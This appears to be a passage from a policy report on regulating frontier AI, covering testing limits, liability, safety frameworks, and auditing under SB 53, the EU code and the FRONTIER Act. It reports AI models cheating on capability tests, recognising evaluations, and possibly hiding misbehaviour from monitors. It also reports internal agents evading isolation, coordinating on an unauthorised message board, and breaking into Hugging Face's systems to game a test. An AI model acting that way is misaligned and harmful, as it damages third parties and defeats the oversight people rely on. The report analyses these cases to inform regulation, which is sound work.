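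A failure rate per attempt can also be a poor guide to the risk from an agent that tries repeatedly. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of completing each, and it makes 100 attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in 10 billion. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about four in a million, roughly 40,000 times higher. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much testing each case requires. Ten failed test attempts at each of four steps are enough to limit the risk of completion to 1% over 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but over only 10 if it erases none. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

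### Ways to learn more from fewer tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses the sample-size problem. It measures how close a model comes to misbehaving on a limited set of queries, then uses the pattern in the most extreme results to estimate what would happen over a much larger number. This can reveal a rare risk before anyone has seen it occur. But the method assumes that test queries resemble later ones, so its forecasts would suit ordinary use better than a new kind of attack. The paper suggests drawing on past usage or a small trial release to make the queries more realistic.

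Kaur instead proposes tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a team of skilled attackers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If a second, independent team has the same success rates, both teams are 81 times as likely to fail against a safe model. But if the attackers can break 85% of safe models too, one team is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe model, so its failure is weak evidence of safety.

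To know those percentages, the developer has to test the team on models already known to be unsafe, and on safe ones. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable models for comparison but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. A legislator could require developers to report that figure. It would make a report of "no harmful outputs found" much easier to interpret, although it would not establish a failure rate as low as one in a million.

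### What capability tests showed in 2026

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published three very different readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, and the reading depends on how the evaluators treat this:

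| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual scoring method and above it under the other two. METR did not consider any of the three results robust. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

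The measure has other weaknesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It adds that measuring the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would require many more tasks, all very short. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human task times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Horizons also vary by field. METR's January notes on the limitations of time horizons put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve using a computer screen by sight. A limit based on software tasks would therefore not reflect a model's ability in biology or fraud.

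Models can also recognise tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a model may learn it in training without anyone intending that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell a test from real use even when it did not say so in its written reasoning. By Anthropic's measure, the model said so less often than the previous version, and a regulator who looked only at that measure would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

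METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about its test environment. Its misbehaviour was fairly obvious, which METR took as a good sign because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, tests before release cannot distinguish a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, and telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

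This is a serious problem for a rule that penalises each observed failure. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, because such training might teach them to conceal their intentions. A developer facing a fine for every bad result would have a financial reason to train its models this way. The observed failure rate would fall, but the regulator could not tell whether the danger had fallen too.

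Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. The two expert organisations had access to much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether it was sufficient. A court enforcing a limit on "unacceptable risk" would have to decide between them.

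### Whether to regulate training or release

A model is easier to test at release than earlier. It is finished, so testers can try the version that customers will get, and the developer has a strong reason to cooperate because it wants to start selling. But the developer may have been using the model internally for months by then, and thieves may have stolen its weights. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them after a problem appears. Supporters of earlier regulation therefore want developers' duties to begin during training.

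During training, the model keeps changing and the developer does not yet know what it will be able to do, but legislators could still define some unwanted results, such as theft of the weights or an agent gaining internet access that the developer had not allowed. These are simple to trace to a company because each training run has an owner, but they are harder to detect because almost all the evidence is in the developer's own records. A company that had to report every failure and pay for each one could save money by looking less carefully.

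Legislators could instead require capability tests at fixed points in training, for example each time training compute doubles. The developer would then learn of a dangerous ability before finishing the model and could strengthen its security. Such a rule governs when the developer tests and what it does next, so it is mostly management-based.

### Internal use and the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing the computer-attack skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The main one was a research model it did not intend to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around these controls, shared information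 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to find ways of cheating on the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study in which METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the breach. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Repeated attempts are most dangerous when one agent's failure does not erase what the others have learned, as was the case here because the agents shared notes.

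The dates show how slowly a developer can detect such an incident in its own systems:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first unauthorised message |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some messages and unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
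| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first message and three days after the victim's announcement. The company says the managers who handled the July investigation did not know how significant the earlier signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

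The first premise of the argument for outcome-based rules holds fairly well in this case, because legislators can easily define unauthorised entry into another company's computers, which is already a crime when a person does it deliberately. But a law that penalised only catastrophes would not have covered this breach, which caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Lawyers could argue about whether this breach qualified.

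The second and third premises depended on OpenAI itself. A 72-hour reporting deadline does little if it starts only when a company recognises an incident, and OpenAI took more than two months to recognise this one. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the signs in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt adds that the investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had been adequate.

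OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a heading that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the activity in the breach as unsafe. If so, the breach is evidence that stronger monitoring could have limited the harm. A safeguard failure rate measured on a public product can then also be irrelevant to the same company's internal work, where developers weaken safeguards to find out what a model can do.

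METR has since proposed two remedies. According to The Decoder, it wants developers to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also offers a way to assess whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. A regulator would learn more from this assessment than from a low incident count, because it directly tests whether harm would be detected, while a low count could mean either that few incidents occurred or that few were noticed.

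### Detecting and tracing harm after release

Developers get far more evidence once the public can use a model. A service that handles millions of requests a day can collect as many cases in a few days as testing before release would in years. A developer could release a model to a small group, measure how often safeguards fail, and widen access only if the rate is low enough. This works for failures the developer can recognise, but it is weak against a patient attacker who makes each request look harmless. It also starts only after some people have access.

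Developers lose most of this evidence if they publish the model's weights. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers often cannot monitor open-weight models and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. The company that trained the model may then be easy to identify but unable to prevent further failures.

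Harm is also harder to trace after release because several people contribute to it. Suppose an attacker asks one company's model for a plan and another's for code, then corrects the mistakes using a textbook. Under the US definition of catastrophic risk, a court would have to decide whether each model made a material contribution and whether the same help was publicly available elsewhere. Each developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded without its model. Good records would help, but the developer has none if the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

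The fourth premise requires large penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the company's own safety framework. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes that in in less than a day. Bad publicity and lost customers also discourage violations, but for the law itself to deter, the penalties would have to be much larger, which usually means making developers liable for the harm.

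### Liability as an outcome-based rule

Strict liability is a purely outcome-based rule. A company pays for the harm it causes, whatever precautions it took, so officials do not have to specify a method or run a test. Under negligence, the usual rule in American accident law, the victim must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to judge the company's methods. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have applied a version of negligence by requiring reasonable care to avoid critical harms and letting the attorney general seek damages if a breach of that duty caused such a harm.

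In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argues that liability works better than regulation when companies know more than officials about the risk, and that it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm or might never face a lawsuit. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, so his analysis supports liability for ordinary harms and regulation for the largest ones.

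Liability can fail to motivate precautions when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that. The precaution therefore saves the developer only $10 million a year in expected damages, so liability gives it no reason to spend the $50 million.

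Insurance can solve part of this problem. An insurer that can observe a company's precautions may charge safer companies less, which rewards care before any harm occurs. But a company that could not pay the full damages has little reason to buy full cover, because the extra insurance would mainly protect its victims. Governments therefore sometimes make insurance compulsory. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion.

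Insurers would find frontier AI harder to price. They have no record of catastrophic losses to base premiums on, and one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. They might cap their cover well below the possible loss, or withdraw it, as insurers did for New Zealand's building certifiers.

Insurance of any size does not address harms that a court could not remedy. Money cannot compensate people who have died, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working court to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. If one in 1,000 incidents of a certain kind would cause $100 billion of damage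 that nobody could pay for, the developer would pay an extra $100 million in damages for each smaller incident.

Weil's proposal would give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes, and a court might apply it to a warning like the Hugging Face breach. Its weakness is that a judge or jury would have to estimate the figure of one in 1,000 from the same evidence that is too thin for officials writing an impact assessment. The prospect of enormous damages could also discourage a company from disclosing a near miss, unless the law punished concealment even more heavily.

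### Regulating uses instead of models

Many critics of frontier laws would regulate what people do with AI and leave model development alone. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal attack them, so its danger depends on who uses it. Regulators who already supervise hospitals or banks can recognize harm in their own fields. Under this approach, developers could experiment freely, and people who commit fraud with AI would face the same laws as other fraudsters.

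This approach makes outcomes easier to measure. If an employer uses AI to choose among 10,000 applicants, officials can compare the decisions across groups. The harm occurs often enough to produce useful statistics, and the responsible employer is easy to identify. An outcome-based rule could work well there without any estimate of what the underlying model might do elsewhere.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models. They cite the EU AI Act and similar state bills, which place duties on many businesses that merely use AI. The cost of compliance discourages those businesses from buying AI products, so developers still bear part of it. Colorado's experience supports their argument, since the state replaced its law on high-risk uses before the main duties took effect. They estimate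 that a law on frontier development would cover only about five to ten American companies. They would direct such a law at the companies themselves, because a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it.

Rules on how models are used also do little to prevent the most dangerous uses. Another criminal offence will not deter someone planning a biological attack, and a single successful attack may be catastrophic. The developer can make such an attack harder in advance. Ball lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security weaknesses and making safeguards resistant to manipulation. During training and internal testing, a model has no outside users. In the Hugging Face case, a law on customers' uses would have applied to nobody, because the model had no customers and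 only OpenAI could have stopped it.

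## Who turns a broad duty into specific requirements

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it decides whether to release a model. The law does not name the tests or state what result should stop a release, so somebody else has to settle those points before an engineer can act on the duty. In an invented example about biological weapons, the detail could come from four places:

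- The legislature writes: "Assess and reduce catastrophic risk before release."
- A regulator adds: "Test whether the model helps beginners with the steps of making a biological weapon."
- A standards body adds: "Use at least 100 beginners, give the model to half of them, and allow both groups the same time."
- The developer adds: "If the group with the model completes 20% more steps, delay release until we have better filters."

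The 20% figure determines whether the model goes on sale. A legislature that asks only for an assessment leaves that decision to the developer, unless it gives a regulator or a private verifier the power to set or reject the figure. Each candidate has a different weakness:

| Who decides | Knowledge of the models | Main incentive | Speed | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low | Public opinion and re-election | Usually slowest | Voters |
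| Regulator | Limited, but can demand records | Avoiding blame for accidents | Months to years | Ministers and courts |
| Standards body | Moderate, through industry members | Often the interests of members' employers | Often years, if it needs consensus | Its members |
| Developer | Highest | Selling the model soon | Days or weeks | Owners, and courts after harm |
| Private verifier | Depends on the access it gets | Keeping its clients and its licence | Weeks or months | Clients and the licensing authority |

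None of the parties in the table has both the best knowledge and the best incentives. Drafters can therefore divide the work, for instance by letting developers propose specific requirements and giving someone else the power to reject them.

### How specific each requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for dividing the work. They place each requirement on a scale from a broad principle ("AI systems should be safe and secure") to a specific rule that requires or forbids a particular act. They apply the scale to individual requirements rather than whole laws because a law can sensibly be vague about testing and exact about reporting. They also distinguish three levels: legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards. Each level adds detail to the one above it, so a statute will rarely be as specific as a technical standard.

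Four questions set the upper limit on how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do experts understand the risk? If they cannot describe the chain of events that leads to harm, a detailed rule may target the wrong thing.
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce the risk? Established best practice makes a specific rule safer to write.
- How important is legal certainty? Firms can usually check more easily whether they have followed a specific rule.
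- Do the firms' interests match the public's? If they do, firms will tend to read a principle as its drafters intended. If they don't, officials need either specific rules or close supervision.

Who should supply the detail also depends on how much each body knows, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that will be, whose incentives fit the law's aim, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise it. For example, a regulator might hesitate to rely on a standards body that industry dominates. The regulator could keep some control by deciding for itself whether following the standard counts as compliance with the law.

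Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023:

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Broad | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Broad, even in standards | Developers |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators |
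| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in AI models | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and developers for AI flaws |
| Labels that identify AI-generated material | Fairly specific where existing standards fit | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
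| Research on AI risks | Broad, except on access for outside researchers | Government institutes for priorities; researchers for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Broad | Standards bodies for objectives; developers for techniques |
| Checking training data | Broad | Mostly developers |

The case for leaving details to developers is stronger for testing than for reporting. Testers have to draw out a model's hidden abilities through prompts, tools or extra training. The best technique varies from model to model, and the developer's own staff know most about it, so a government protocol could soon be out of date. Reporting is easier to specify because officials already know roughly what information they need. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep that information secret, which is an argument for giving them less discretion.

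The method helps structure the choice between a principle and a rule, but it gives no weights for cases where the answers conflict. For example, if experts understand a risk poorly and firms have strong incentives to ignore it, the poor understanding favours a principle while the incentives favour a rule, and the drafter has to decide which matters more. Schuett and colleagues call the method a coarse tool and admit substantial uncertainty about where each practice belongs.

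### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators start with principles for most practices, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely supervise how developers comply, and governments should urgently hire people able to judge the results. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. The requirements should become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise.

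American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. The detailed rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many considered them too burdensome. But because the US military had developed nuclear technology, officials at first knew more about it than industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than industry, so they would be more likely to write the wrong detailed rules.

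The recommendation to start with principles rests on seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are new.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators lack expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
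7. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Events since the chapter appeared in 2024 mostly support its claims about risks and practices. A rule requiring developers to test one agent at a time would probably have missed the cooperation behind the Hugging Face breach. METR's conflicting readings for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even a leading test is not ready to be used as a legal limit. But the outlines of good practice are clearer. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks it compared, so a legislature can already list what a developer's plan must cover.

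Both developers and outsiders can invent good practices, so the claim that developers are the best inventors is only partly right. Schuett and colleagues point out that OpenAI developed an influential method of training models on human feedback, but they credit METR, a non-profit, with first developing the policies that tie safeguards to capabilities. Companies then copied these policies. Outsiders do, however, need developers' cooperation to try their practices on unreleased models.

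There is good evidence that developers' incentives diverge from the public's. Google and xAI promised transparency at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 that July, both before publishing the models' safety documentation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI limited the period that outside investigators could examine. These cases do not settle whether rules or principles are better. Companies might interpret a principle in their own favour or exploit gaps in a rule, as Schuett and colleagues note, so someone has to supervise them under either approach.

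Regulators know more than they did in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested several frontier models before release, though it has relied on companies agreeing to give it access. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that outsiders can judge a safety argument without first writing detailed rules. If the developer disputes their judgment, a regulator needs a legal rule for who prevails when the evidence is unclear. A safety case can provide that rule by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

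In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, complaining of "legal uncertainties". Its refusal tested the assumption about legal uncertainty. It shows that a rich company dislikes uncertainty, but Meta could plainly afford the lawyers. The assumption would be weaker if the frontier laws covered small firms.

### Developer-written safety frameworks

SB 53 leaves most of the detail to developers. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe how it draws on national and international standards and industry best practice. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

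The developer has to follow the framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But California's attorney general, who enforces the law, cannot reject a framework merely because its thresholds are too lenient.

The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to test a model every week during training and another promises to test "when appropriate". If both go a month without testing, only the company with the stricter promise has clearly broken the law. Vague promises carry less legal risk, though customers and journalists may penalise them.

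A company can also write an exception into its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with those conditions, one developer's weak safeguards could lower what another legally has to do.

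The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would limit this freedom. Under the July text, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them at least once a year. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but officials could gradually add rules where practice had settled. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, but 180 days is very little time for a new office to acquire the necessary expertise.

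### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union uses a voluntary code to add detail to broad duties in its AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and roughly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Drafting began in September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

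The code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They must write a safety framework, send it to the Commission's AI Office, and submit a report on each model they put on the market. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

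The drafters were most specific about reporting. A developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The drafters gave developers more discretion over how much risk is acceptable. Each developer defines its own risk levels and criteria, then justifies them to the AI Office. Schuett and colleagues favour a similar split between detailed rules and developer discretion.

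A company that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the act, while a company that refuses has the same duties under the act and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but it protects a company less than following a formal European standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

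The main difference from SB 53 is that a European developer has to satisfy a regulator. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself, order changes and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will judge the risk levels that developers choose.

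The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that a special drafting group can work faster than a standards body. The code took about ten months to write, while the technical standards for high-risk AI were still missing in late 2025. But companies had a large part in the drafting, and several campaign groups complained that the drafts became weaker over time.

### Regulatory markets and verification for a legal benefit

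A government could instead pay for expertise indirectly, by creating a market for it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme works as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. Private companies apply for licences to act as regulators and show how their methods would achieve that result.
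3. Each AI developer must buy the services of one licensed regulator but may choose which.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they comply.
5. The government measures the results and suspends or removes the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Competition should reward private regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the required result. They can also pay higher salaries than a government and change their methods without waiting for legislation. The scheme fails if the government cannot measure the result, because developers will then choose the cheapest or most lenient regulator and officials will have no grounds to revoke its licence. This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes, because no affordable number of tests can show that the risk is low enough.

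Ball would make the system voluntary. A developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when users misused its models. Ball wants several such bodies so that they can compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might breach competition law by exchanging it directly.

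Whether a developer will pay for verification depends on how much legal protection it provides. Suppose a developer faces a 10% yearly chance of a $200 million claim and would lose half of such cases, for an expected cost of $10 million a year. If verification cuts the chance of losing to 20%, it saves $6 million a year, and the developer would pay $3 million a year for it. If verification cuts the chance only to 45%, it saves $1 million a year, and the developer would decline at that price. If verification blocked all such claims, it would be worth the most to the developer, but accident victims would get nothing from the developer.

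California considered a bargain of this kind in SB 813. Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. An early version would have created a rebuttable presumption in favour of certified developers, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed the presumption before passing the bill.

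### Audits in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 only people registered with the state may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The state calls these credentialed auditors independent verification organisations, the same name the FRONTIER Act gives its licensed bodies, but their role is much weaker. Neither California law requires a developer to buy an audit.

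Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, a yearly audit would establish whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and an IVO would judge whether the framework was good enough.

| Law or bill | Who must use it | What the outsider checks | Who hires the outsider | Legal benefit for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer; auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company that wants an audit | A court may take the audit into account |
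| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer | None specific to the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Very large frontier developers | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | The developer | None specific to the assessment |

California's audits could establish little about the safety of frontier developers. SB 53 mostly requires them to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor checking compliance with it might confirm only that a company kept weak promises. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 defined audits more broadly, to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on compliance with state law.

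SB 813 also offers developers little in return. If someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq reads this to mean that a court may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. The vague wording protects injured people better than the original presumption would have, but it may not persuade many developers to pay for an audit.

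On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to speed up both laws, with criteria for the voluntary credential due by 1 May 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification bodies inside frontier companies and having those bodies check the companies' safety frameworks. Either change would bring California closer to the FRONTIER Act.

Under the federal bill, an IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weaknesses, and the IVO would then have seven days to state whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

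Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, very large developers face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, refusing it access or not answering its reports. The bill's verification section lists no separate fine for answering a report but rejecting its advice. The IVO's influence would come mainly from its published findings and from the government's power to suspend a model in an emergency. Ignoring moderate criticism could therefore cost a developer less than refusing the assessment.

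### Whether developers could buy lenient verdicts

In all these schemes, companies choose the people who check them. Credit-rating agencies have worked this way since the 1970s. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. US regulators gave the ratings legal force by using them in rules about how much capital banks must hold.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. Banks could take their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of those securities were later downgraded. The agencies also made honest errors about house prices, so leniency does not explain the whole failure.

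Competition among the agencies seems to have made matters worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, the third-largest agency, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher grades that predicted defaults less well. This raises a concern about Ball's proposal, which relies on several private bodies competing for clients. His safeguards against a race to the bottom would have to overcome a strong commercial incentive.

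An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when a regulator assigns, pays and checks them. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

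The American measures adopt only some of these safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would forbid payments for the yearly audit that depend on its result, and would bar the auditor and the client from having a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding for IVOs, and could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings. AB 1405 bars auditors with conflicts of interest, and forbids any auditor to review their own earlier work or seek a job with the client during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would also have banned auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit.

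Developers would still choose their own auditors under both approaches and could replace a strict one when the contract ended. A government could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from fees on developers. Gujarat used a similar system for factory pollution audits, though measuring smoke is far simpler than judging a frontier model.

An IVO could also lose its licence if the models it verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason to put criticism in writing, but the threat may be remote. If a lenient IVO leaves a client with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. The Under Secretary would therefore have to repeat assessments to identify most lenient IVOs.

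The FRONTIER Act would also weaken IVOs' financial incentive to be careful by protecting them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, since no auditor could pay for a $100 billion loss. But Congress could preserve some of the incentive by capping an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fees.

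### Scarce expertise and conflicting standards

Verification also needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed industry associations among the bill's opponents. These associations had an interest in avoiding audits, but Bennett's point is consistent with METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the same evidence.

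Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator delegates work that it cannot check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down by moving part of the tail. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis listed a maximum of 0.6 degrees per movement, but the final version of the software could move the tail part 2.5 degrees. Some FAA engineers learned of the larger figure only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people. In 2020, Congress tightened supervision of the manufacturers' employees who do certification work for the FAA.

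The FRONTIER Act would deal with the shortage partly by not requiring very large developers to use an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client. An IVO could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for their work, and expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent. California lets former employees of a developer become auditors, but an auditing firm cannot assign anyone to a subject they were responsible for at the client within the past 12 months.

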